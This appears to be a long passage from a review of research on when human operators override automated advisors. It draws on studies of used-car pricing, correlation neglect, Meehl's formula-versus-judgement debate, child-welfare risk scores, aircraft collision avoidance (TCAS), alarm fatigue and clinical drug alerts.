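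Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. The AI advisor was right about 75% of the cars. Participants overrode 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice. They were therefore 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, but needed to be three times as likely to match the AI's own accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across groups, depending on how much of its reasoning the advisor showed. The most accurate group did better mainly because it followed the AI more often, though it also overrode less of the wrong advice than the least accurate group did.

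Some people can tell when to override an automated advisor. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI that helps people check whether cases meet the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and with its help they generally did better than unassisted reviewers or the AI alone. This may be partly because a reviewer can check a case file against a written requirement, while a car buyer cannot look up the right price.

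Operators can also do better than the advisor alone by overriding it only where it is weak. Suppose navigation software recommends the better of two routes on 950 trips out of 1,000. On 40 of the trips, the driver knows about a road closure that is missing from the software's data, and on 30 of those 40 the software recommends the wrong route. A driver who overrides it on only those 40 trips corrects 30 mistakes and makes 10 new ones. Accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, although a 4% override rate would look like almost complete reliance on the software.

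### More than two options and unequal stakes

The formula counts every override of wrong advice as a success. That is correct when there are only two options, but a driver who rejects a bad route may choose another bad one. If the replacement is right with probability g, h in the formula becomes gh. In the example with the 85% advisor, an operator whose replacements are right 60% of the time gains 4.5 correct decisions per 100 by overriding wrong advice, instead of 7.5, and joint accuracy falls to 76.75%.

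Overriding can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy, if following wrong advice does more harm than overriding right advice. Suppose it does twice as much. The ratio needed with the 85% advisor then falls by half, to 2.8, and the operator's ratio of 3.3 is high enough. Per 100 recommendations, following everything causes 30 units of harm, from 15 mistakes at 2 units each. The operator's overrides reduce the total to 27.75 units, with 12.75 from overriding right advice and 15 from following the 7.5 wrong recommendations that remain. If overriding right advice were the more harmful mistake, the ratio needed would rise instead.

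The formula also assumes that h and f stay the same when the advisor changes. People may override a better advisor less often, so the 95% column in the table shows what happens to someone who does not adapt. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a finding by Dunning and colleagues that people tend to rely too much on highly capable AI and too little on less capable AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

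The calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that the doctor's evidence was new. If the software had already accounted for the patient having tolerated both drugs, this fact should not change the doctor's estimate of whether the alert is correct. Counting it again is correlation neglect, which means treating advice as independent of one's own view when both are based on the same facts.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether a doctor and an AI judge independently, using the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their judgements are independent, it is 83.1%. But if both react to the same mark on the same scan, and so always flag the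 same patients, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who overlooked this correlation would be confident in a diagnosis that is wrong more than nine times in ten.

In that example, correlation neglect makes the doctor too ready to accept advice that agrees with their own view. It can also cause needless overrides. Suppose dosing software recommends a low dose because a test shows that a patient's kidneys work poorly. If the doctor then lowers the dose further because of the same result, the patient may get too little of the drug.

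In Amin and colleagues' model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from some of the clues in a common pool, all equally informative. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. An ideally rational person allows for the overlap, so the advice can never make their estimates worse on average. A person with correlation neglect combines the two estimates as though they had no clues in common, so the shared clues count twice.

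The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let t₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, t₁ that of the person's clues and t₂ that of the AI's clues, and let T be the sum of all three. The average squared error is 1/(t₀ + t₁) for the person alone and 1/(t₀ + t₂) for the AI alone. For a person who receives the AI's advice and neglects the correlation, it is:

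1/T + 2λt₂/T²

The term 1/T is the error the person would have if the clues really were independent, and the rest is the penalty for overlap. If λ is below 1/2, advice always helps, however weak the AI is. If λ is above 1/2, advice helps only when t₂ is greater than (2λ − 1)(t₀ + t₁). For example, when t₀ and t₁ are both 1 and λ is 0.6, the errors are:

| Precision of the AI's clues | Person alone | Person with advice | AI alone |
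|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 |

The weakest AI makes the person slightly less accurate. An AI as good as the person makes the pair more accurate than either alone. The strongest AI also helps the person, but it would be more accurate alone, because the person gives their own clues too much weight. The model assumes that the person knows how accurate both parties are and misjudges only how much their clues overlap. It also assumes that the person blends two estimates, so it applies more directly to numerical advice than to a command to climb.

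Laboratory evidence suggests that correlation neglect, which leads people to double-count related pieces of information, is common but depends on the task. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) scored participants on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the correlation and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 in their main experiment but 0.00 in a simpler version, so people can make the correction when the problem is easy enough.

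The data Berger and colleagues analysed suggest that people and AI systems often err on the same cases. The researchers took cases where one person had disagreed with the AI and looked at what a second person chose without seeing any advice. When the AI was wrong, the second person made the same choice as the AI 53% of the time. A doctor who asks a colleague to settle such a disagreement may therefore get the AI's wrong answer again.

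Agreement between assessments can persuade people even when it carries no information. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate AI assessments based on a car's photographs and its specifications. They chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who saw the separate assessments overrode 25% of the right advice, compared with 30% for those who didn't, and 36% of the wrong advice, compared with 42%. The difference came from the cars on which the assessments agreed. The mistake was understandable, since trusting agreement is often sensible.

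*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities overall to adopt a correct answer from an AI. They missed 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their own wrong answer.

By contrast, the photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues provides some evidence that people do not double-count information they share with an AI. Participants who already thought it at least 62% likely that a person was over 21 hardly changed their estimate, on average, when the AI agreed. They would have become more confident if they had treated the AI as an independent witness. However, less than half of the participants clearly kept their estimates nearly unchanged individually, so some may have double-counted.

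Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. In the 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice.

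## Information the operator has and the advisor lacks

An operator has the best reason to override an automated advisor when they know a decisive fact that the advisor does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* gives the standard example. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should reject the prediction, because the formula leaves out broken legs, which are rare but outweigh almost everything it includes.

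Meehl also warned that people who are free to override a formula see broken legs too often. Suppose a formula is right in 90 cases out of 100, and two of its ten mistakes involve something as plain as a broken leg. An observer who corrects only those two raises accuracy to 92%. But if the observer also mistakes irrelevant facts for broken legs, three such overrides are enough to cancel the gain. Ten would lower accuracy to about 84%, because about nine of them would replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

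### People against formulas

Studies comparing people with formulas support the warning. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) collected 136 studies in which people and a formula predicted the same thing, such as a diagnosis, a bankruptcy or a parole violation. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, people were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. In most of the studies, people had all the information the formula used, and more. Grove and Meehl hoped to find a field in which people did better, but the eight studies in which they did had nothing obvious in common.

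A 1943 study by Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used an aptitude test and high-school results. The counsellors had both of these, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse than it for men.

The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes in his book, defended human judgement by arguing that percentages describe groups. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. That is true if something else about the delinquent changes the odds, but Allport's objection includes no way to recognise it. Other defenders say that professionals can use both judgement and statistics. Grove and Meehl answer that anyone deciding about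 a particular patient or applicant still has to combine the facts by one method or the other.

A better reply is that a person can lose to a formula overall and still know something useful. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a simple model:

outcome = X + U + noise

expert's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

Suppose X is recorded in the data and only the expert can observe U. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is above or below average, so an algorithm that uses the exact value of X can easily be more accurate. Even so, the expert's prediction contains information about U, which no algorithm could extract from X alone. Comparing their accuracy would not reveal this.

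### A test for private information

Alur and colleagues devised a test of whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks, and tried it on emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Guidelines recommend assessing these patients' risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The score does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a physician can find out by asking.

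The test pairs patients who have the same values for all nine facts. Suppose a physician admits one patient in a pair and sends the other home. If physicians know nothing useful beyond the nine facts, that choice is no better than chance, so swapping the two decisions should help as often as it hurts. Alur and colleagues randomly swapped decisions across all the pairs 1,000 times and counted how often the swapped decisions did as well as the real ones. If the swapped decisions rarely do as well, the physicians must be using information beyond the nine facts.

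The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. Alur and colleagues counted a patient as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or were sent home and readmitted within 30 days. In a run with 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the two patients' decisions would have changed the number of mistakes in only 44 pairs, because in the rest both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. The swap would have increased the number of mistakes in 42 of those 44 pairs. The chance of getting 42 or more heads in 44 coin tosses is about one in 18 billion.

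The physicians therefore had private information. But they were also less accurate than simple cut-offs on the score:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share admitted among those who needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Some of the physicians' mistakes probably came from deliberate caution, since sending home a patient with a dangerous bleed is much worse than filling a bed unnecessarily. Still, admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have spared many patients a hospital stay and missed few who needed one. The physicians' knowledge would be most valuable for correcting the score, but the test does not show how well they would do that.

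The test also does not show that the information has to stay private. A hospital could add blood thinner use to the score, just as a delivery company can train its software on the routes that experienced drivers prefer. The test also assumes that admission does not itself change the outcome, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that expert decisions often do affect outcomes.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

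A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see what people do when an advisor is working from bad data. Call workers at the county's hotline decide whether to have reports of possible child abuse or neglect investigated. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20, computed from administrative records, that reflects the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. If the placement score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software miscalculated some scores, though most were still close to the correct ones.

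In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

The workers paid attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, although the share of all cases investigated stayed at about 45%. But they did not rely on the score alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, since the county opened a case for services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score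 was too low, compared with 15% of the others investigated in that range.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They overrode the mandatory label in 34% of all cases and in 43% of the cases where it was a mistake, and investigated the other 57% of those mistaken cases. Below the top of the scale, they showed no clear tendency to discount inflated scores. One possible reason is that a worrying record gives a worker grounds to investigate, but the absence of one does not prove that a child is safe.

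Workers could override a wrong score without noticing that anything was wrong with it, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct data. The tool lacked some of this information only because of the fault, and the study cannot separate that information from what callers told the workers. The workers had also learned to read those records before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

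### What college advisors learn from students

Facts that come up in conversation are harder to put in a database. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for evidence that advisors use such facts at Georgia State University, where software flags students at academic risk. Their data come from a randomised trial that gave 520 students intensive advising supported by the software and 517 students the usual advising. The intensive programme raised grades and graduation rates there, but none of the other ten institutions in the trial saw significant benefits. Schechtman and colleagues wanted to know how much of Georgia State's success was due to its advisors.

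Schechtman and colleagues adapted the swapping test. After each meeting, advisors had recorded which of 20 actions they took, such as recommending a schedule or warning a student about slow progress towards a degree. The researchers paired students with nearly identical records and swapped the advisors' actions between them. For five of the 20 actions, the real choices were more closely related to students' grades or continued enrolment than the swapped ones. Those five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions analysed, so the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the advisors' actions were potentially "expertly targeted" using information the software lacked.

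That estimate is generous because it counts every instance of the five actions. Advisors recommended schedules, one of the five actions, to most students, and a student who asks about next term's classes is probably planning to return anyway. The researchers also matched students mainly on what the university knew at enrollment, so an advisor who reacted to last term's grades would seem to have private information, even though software could easily use those grades too.

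The test is also less conclusive here than in the emergency department, because advisors were trying to change the outcome rather than predict it. Three of the five actions were associated with worse outcomes. Advisors may have found struggling students whom the software would have missed, or their advice may have done harm. Schechtman and colleagues prove that such questions cannot be answered from data on records, actions and outcomes alone, so they also read the advisors' notes.

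The notes make the first explanation more plausible. One student needed all their classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult. Another had no permanent home. A third wanted to put off a maths course because they needed a break, and the advisor persuaded them to take it to stay on track. However, the most common reason for urging a student to make an appointment was low engagement, such as missing an earlier appointment, which software could record. The researchers did not have the software's past risk scores, so they could not say how often advisors disagreed with it.

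These findings do not contradict the 1943 study, in which interviews gave counsellors no advantage over an equation. Private information can be more useful for choosing what to do than for predicting what will happen. For example, a student's difficulty with walking may be of little use in predicting their average grade, but it matters a great deal when choosing their classes.

### When a pilot can see the other aircraft

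A pilot who looks out of the window also has information that the collision avoidance system TCAS lacks. Visual contact was the most common reason that pilots in the survey gave for not following a TCAS command, but a pilot may watch the wrong aircraft or misjudge its height, and the other aircraft may change course. EUROCONTROL reports one incident in which the crew of a business jet kept descending towards a runway with a small Cessna in sight, and the Cessna then turned and descended towards them.

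A more serious encounter took place north of Tenerife on 20 November 2011, between two Boeing 757s carrying 460 people. A Finnair aircraft was cruising at 39,000 feet and a Thomas Cook aircraft at 37,000. A radar fault made the Thomas Cook aircraft appear higher, and the controller cleared the Finnair aircraft to descend through the Thomas Cook aircraft's actual altitude.

The official Spanish investigation, *Report IN-050/2011* (2012), reconstructs what followed with a simulation based on radar data. TCAS instructed the Finnair crew to stop descending and, a second later, to climb. At the same moment it instructed the Thomas Cook crew to descend, and they began to do so. The Finnair crew could see the other aircraft and descended faster instead. Both aircraft were now descending, with Finnair 259 feet above Thomas Cook and descending at 4,200 feet a minute. Six seconds later Finnair had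 passed below Thomas Cook, and TCAS reversed both commands, instructing Thomas Cook to climb and Finnair to keep descending. At one point, radar showed the aircraft 0.9 nautical miles apart horizontally and 100 feet apart vertically.

The Finnair crew said they had sped up their descent before the command to climb arrived. In the simulation, the first two commands came only a second apart, so the exact order is hard to establish. The investigators blamed the incident mainly on the controller's clearance and listed the crew's response as a contributing factor.

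According to *B752 / B752, en-route, north of Tenerife Spain 2011*, a summary of the case, the crew reported keeping the other aircraft in sight throughout. They could not see that TCAS had told the other pilots to descend. TCAS, the automated advisor, also had information the crew lacked, and in this case it mattered more than what the crew could see.

Cockpit displays can mislead in a similar way. EUROCONTROL describes a Boeing 777 crew who did not follow a TCAS command to descend because their traffic display showed the other aircraft below them. They thought descending would bring them closer to it, but it was climbing at 3,300 feet a minute, and the command was meant to take them beneath it. The display shows pilots part of the data that TCAS has already used, so, unlike knowledge of a broken leg, it gives them no information that the advisor lacks.

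### Showing the basis for an alert

Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, studied disagreements between pilots and alerting systems in simulated landings on parallel runways. In their earlier experiment, an aircraft on the neighbouring approach veered towards the one flown by airline pilots. When the collision avoidance system TCAS issued commands, pilots did not comply in 40% of cases, and near misses were more common when they did not comply. Some displays also marked the other aircraft's normal path. Pilots liked this, but they complied less often and had more near misses with it.

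A follow-up experiment suggested a reason. Nineteen people, only two of them airline pilots, pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft was veering towards them. On average they pressed it when the aircraft was about 1,350 feet to the side, whether it was approaching quickly or slowly. TCAS instead estimates the time left before a collision. In 42% of the cases where the other aircraft approached quickly, the participants reacted too late for any of six avoidance manoeuvres to work.

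Pritchett and Hansman then tried displaying the rule behind the alerts, using two different rules. The simpler one triggered an alert when the other aircraft entered a fixed zone between the two approach paths. It was easy to draw but produced more false alarms and late alerts. The better rule was based on the probability of collision, and its boundary changed shape with the other aircraft's heading, speed and bank. Twelve people, none of them airline crew, tried each combination of alerts and displays.

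Participants generally reacted closest to the time of the alert when the display showed the rule that had triggered it. This suggests that people agree more with an alert when they can see its basis, but the improvement was statistically significant only for alerts based on the simpler rule. For those alerts, displaying the other rule also produced a significant improvement. Closer agreement is useful only if the rule is good, since a person who reacts at the same time as a late alert also reacts too late.

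### Telling real private information from the feeling of having it

A physician who learns that a patient takes blood thinners and a pilot who sees another aircraft may feel equally sure that they know something the advisor does not. Their experience does not settle whether they are right to act on it. Grove and Meehl found that neither experience nor professional training made much difference to how accurate people were compared with formulas.

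A more useful question is whether the advisor has already taken the fact into account, which operators can answer more easily if they can see what the advice is based on. It also matters how much the operator has to guess to get from the fact to the decision. A broken leg requires almost no guessing. A pilot who sees another aircraft knows where it is now but has to guess where it will be in 20 seconds, which may depend on a command that only the other crew can hear. An advisor who knows that a student cannot walk far has less to guess than one who senses that a student lacks motivation.

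How often an operator finds such facts is another clue, because a very accurate advisor cannot often be missing a decisive one.

The swapping test can detect private information without relying on how sure people feel, but it needs many cases. In the emergency department study, only 44 of 1,000 pairs were informative. A physician who had treated 100 such patients would provide at most 50 pairs, and at that rate about two would be informative. A hospital could therefore establish that its physicians as a group knew something the score left out, but not which of them did.

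## False alarms, workload and time pressure

Operators also depart from advice when they have no information that the advisor lacks. Some have stopped taking its alarms seriously, or are too busy to deal with them. Others mean to comply but act too late, too weakly or in the wrong direction.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response to alarms after earlier ones have proved false. Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, describes laboratory experiments on how false alarms affect fear and behaviour. Participants received a series of warnings before an electric shock and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, so Breznitz designed a later experiment that put people under time pressure. Public warnings about hazards with a high rate of false alarms also become less effective over time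 at getting people to act in advance, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023).

In a later experiment, reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students worked on a demanding task while responding to alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of them roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a pattern known as probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none. More urgent alarms and an easier main task changed these rates only modestly.

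Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75 of 100 alarms are true, and a student responds to 75 chosen at random. On average, 56.25 of those will be true and 6.25 of the 25 ignored alarms will be false, so the student will be right 62.5 times. A student who responded to every alarm would be right 75 times. If only 25 of the alarms are true, a student who matches will again be right 62.5 times on average, and one who ignores every alarm will be right 75 times. If a share p of alarms is true, the expected share of correct decisions under matching is p² + (1 − p)², which is never higher than the share from the better of two simple strategies, responding to every alarm or ignoring every alarm.

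*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports less matching in four experiments with 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while a monitor showed a red or green light for each container of product. They could send the container back for reworking or let it pass. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two.

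Manzey and colleagues used a monitor that always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. They changed only how common faults were. When about 5% of containers were faulty, 10% of the alarms were correct. When about 82% were faulty, 90% of the alarms were correct. The same device can therefore give mostly false alarms in a workplace where faults are rare and mostly correct ones where faults are common.

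In the first experiment, the students had no way to check a red light. Of the 21 students whose red lights were correct at least 70% of the time, 16 responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 whose red lights were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Both kinds of mistake carried equal penalties, so under the threshold rule it was best to ignore any alarm less than 50% likely to be correct, and many of the students who ignored the lights were acting sensibly. Groups with less reliable alarms also completed more supply orders because they spent less time responding to red lights.

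### Time to check

Operators can often check an alarm before deciding. In the other three experiments, students could inspect the container to find out for certain whether it was faulty, but they could not work on their orders meanwhile.

| Experiment | Could students check? | Other tasks | Usual response when 10% of alarms were correct | Usual response when 70% were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
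| 1 | No | One | Ignore | Comply |
| 2 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | Check | Check |
| 3 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | Check | Check |
| 4 | Yes | Two | Ignore | Comply without checking |

Being able to check the alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect in the second experiment. Students whose alarms were correct only 10% of the time made the right decision on 98% of them, compared with 82% for students whose alarms were correct 70% of the time, because the latter more often complied without checking. Checking took time, so students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

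Making each check take nearly twice as long had little effect, but giving students another task brought the cry-wolf effect back. With the added task, three of the 12 students whose alarms were correct 10% of the time ignored more than 90% of them. A doctor may therefore be more likely to ignore an unreliable alert when the waiting room is full, even if checking it takes no longer than usual.

The students were also more worried about missing a fault than the points justified. Ignoring an alarm with a 30% chance of being correct is as likely to be a mistake as following one with a 70% chance. Even with the extra task, students checked the 30% alarms more often than the 70% alarms.

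### False alarms and the trust people place in silence

The luggage-screening experiment described earlier suggested that false alarms reduce both compliance with warnings and reliance on silence. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers should reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a button when the gauge left its safe range, which happened on half of the trials.

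One group had no help, and the other three each heard spoken alerts from a different automated aid. The first was perfect. The second caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alerts were correct. The third gave no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

Misses did not harm compliance. After a correct alert, students took 0.37 seconds on average to respond if their aid was prone to misses and 0.41 seconds if it was perfect. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, probably because they looked at the gauge first, while students with no aid took 0.91 seconds on comparable trials. The false-alarm group was also worse than the unaided group at telling real failures from normal readings, so these students would have been better off without the aid.

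False alarms also appeared to reduce reliance. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so students had no reason to watch the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet during those periods they kept the target less well centred than students with a perfect aid did, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss, so false alarms could damage trust in the whole system. They also suggest that the students may have been reading the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert quickly. In that case, they may have trusted the aid's silence and doubted only its alerts.

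The chemical-plant experiments suggest otherwise. When the students could not check, they accepted nearly all green lights if at least 86% of those were correct, whether 10% or 50% of the red lights were correct. But Manzey and colleagues varied how often faults occurred, so groups with more false alarms also had fewer misses, which may have offset any loss of reliance caused by the false alarms. The gauge experiment is a better test because it kept misses at zero, although each group had only about eight students.

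Experiments on driving also suggest that false alarms reduce the benefit of warnings more than some other errors do. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, early warnings helped people spot hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner even when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. But at the same reliability, the warnings did not help when the errors included false alarms. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

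### Alert fatigue

Prescribing software can produce a similar effect, called alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many unimportant alerts that they start to overlook important ones. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied software whose designers had tried to avoid this, used in 36 primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Experts had repeatedly revised its list of about 5,000 drug interactions to reduce false alarms. The software blocked life-threatening combinations outright and did not interrupt doctors for the least serious ones. The study covered the alerts in between, which warn of serious injury but can be overridden.

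From 2009 to 2011, the software issued 24,849 of these alerts, and prescribers overrode 60% of them. Reviewers examined 496 of the overrides and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides involved drug combinations that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

Slight and colleagues selected eight overrides for review from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so 68.2% is not an estimate for the practices as a whole. The figure may reflect the alerts more than the prescribers' judgement. If a doctor overrides every alert without reading any, the share of appropriate overrides equals the share of alerts that did not need to be followed. A doctor who overrides more selectively should have a higher share.

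The reviewers first judged each override mainly by the combination of drugs, then checked the patient's chart to see what the prescriber had done. Prescribers had promised to "monitor as recommended" in 121 of the appropriate overrides, but did so in only 43. They adjusted the dose as promised, or did the monitoring needed to decide on a dose, in 21 of 35 cases. Overall, they carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. If an override counts as appropriate only when the prescriber also follows through, the appropriate share falls from 68% to 43%.

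Two other studies give very different results:

| Alerts | Number issued | Override rate | Overrides reviewed | Share judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, Harvard-affiliated practices | 24,849 | 60% | 496 | 68% |
| Drugs and doses for patients with poor kidney function, same practices | 4,120 | 78% | 289 | 29% |
| All drug alerts, two hospitals in Riyadh | 4,446,730 | 95% | 307 | 79% |

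The kidney figures come from Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. They judged 28% of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate among the most frequent overriders, and 32% among other prescribers. For kidney alerts, at least, reviewing only the most frequent overriders would have made little difference to the result. However, the other prescribers also overrode most of their alerts (79%).

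The Riyadh figures come from *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022). The reviewers deliberately looked at many rare types of alert. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the share of appropriate overrides from 79% to about 87%.

### Careless doctors or badly chosen alerts?

A high override rate could mean that doctors are ignoring good advice or that the software is giving bad advice. The Riyadh hospitals provide the best evidence for the second explanation. For inpatients, the software issued 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered, more than most people would read carefully. About 80% of all alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and a doctor could trigger several by combining tablets of different strengths to make up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin.

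Slight and colleagues concluded that prescribers were still overriding important warnings even though the alerts were carefully chosen and the software gave relatively few false alarms. The volume of alerts is also a weak explanation for the overrides in these practices. Cho and colleagues counted 197,288 alerts of all kinds for 1,718 prescribers over three years, an average of less than one a week each, though busy prescribers must have seen many more.

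Cho and colleagues found that prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts over the three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the others. Alert fatigue would produce this difference, but a habit of overriding could also generate more alerts. Most of the overrides the researchers reviewed were for renewed prescriptions, and a doctor who overrides an alert and keeps the patient on the drug will probably see the same alert at the next renewal.

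Reviewing only overrides cannot settle the dispute, because it leaves out the alerts that doctors accepted. If 68% of the 14,966 overrides in the interaction study were appropriate, doctors overrode about 4,770 alerts that they should have followed. The published figures don't show how many of the 9,883 accepted alerts were worth following. If all of them were, doctors overrode every unnecessary alert and only a third of the necessary ones, which would show considerable skill. If the accepted alerts had the same mix of necessary and unnecessary alerts as the overridden ones, doctors overrode 60% of both kinds and did no better than chance.

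The share of overrides that are appropriate also varies by type of alert. In Riyadh, reviewers judged 86% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts, but only 62% for known drug allergies and 43% for newly recorded ones. The high figure for duplicate-drug alerts mostly reflects badly chosen alerts, while the inappropriate overrides of allergy alerts are harder to excuse. The duplicate-drug alerts may have contributed to those as well, by giving doctors constant practice in dismissing warnings.

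### An AI tool that doctors stopped opening

Software can avoid interrupting people by waiting for them to ask for advice, but busy people may not ask. A 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine* tested a tool of this kind, SHAKED, in an emergency department over four weeks. SHAKED is built on several large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. *From Apparent Stroke to Suspected Abuse* (Hadar, 2026) reports that Rambam hospital in Israel uses SHAKED to analyse emergency patients' data in real time and identify problems doctors might miss.

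*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial of an AI tool for emergency departments. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. The share of doctors using it fell from 68% to 30% over the study. False alarms are unlikely to explain the decline, because expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

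Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a doctor had a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift, that chance would fall to about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue. That may be right for the fall within shifts, although the number of waiting patients may also change over a shift. Fatigue is a less convincing explanation for the fall over four weeks, because doctors presumably start each shift rested. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the tool was useful for. They still used it selectively, and the odds of use were about three times as high when they were consulting radiologists.

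A doctor who does not open the tool has not seen its advice, so they have not rejected it. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms this is disuse, and a log of overrides would not include it.

Alerts can also come from many systems at once. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI technology during a 12-hour night shift. While she checks on one patient, a remote nurse alerts her that another might fall. The story cannot show how common such shifts are, but it illustrates why testing one tool at a time may underestimate the total workload. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* lists alert fatigue among the reasons for poor adoption of AI tools in emergency and intensive care.

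### Late, weak and mistaken responses

Pilots cannot put off a TCAS command until they are less busy. Many of their deviations are probably unintended. In the EUROCONTROL radar study, a weak response was more than three times as common as no response, even after allowing for reaction time.

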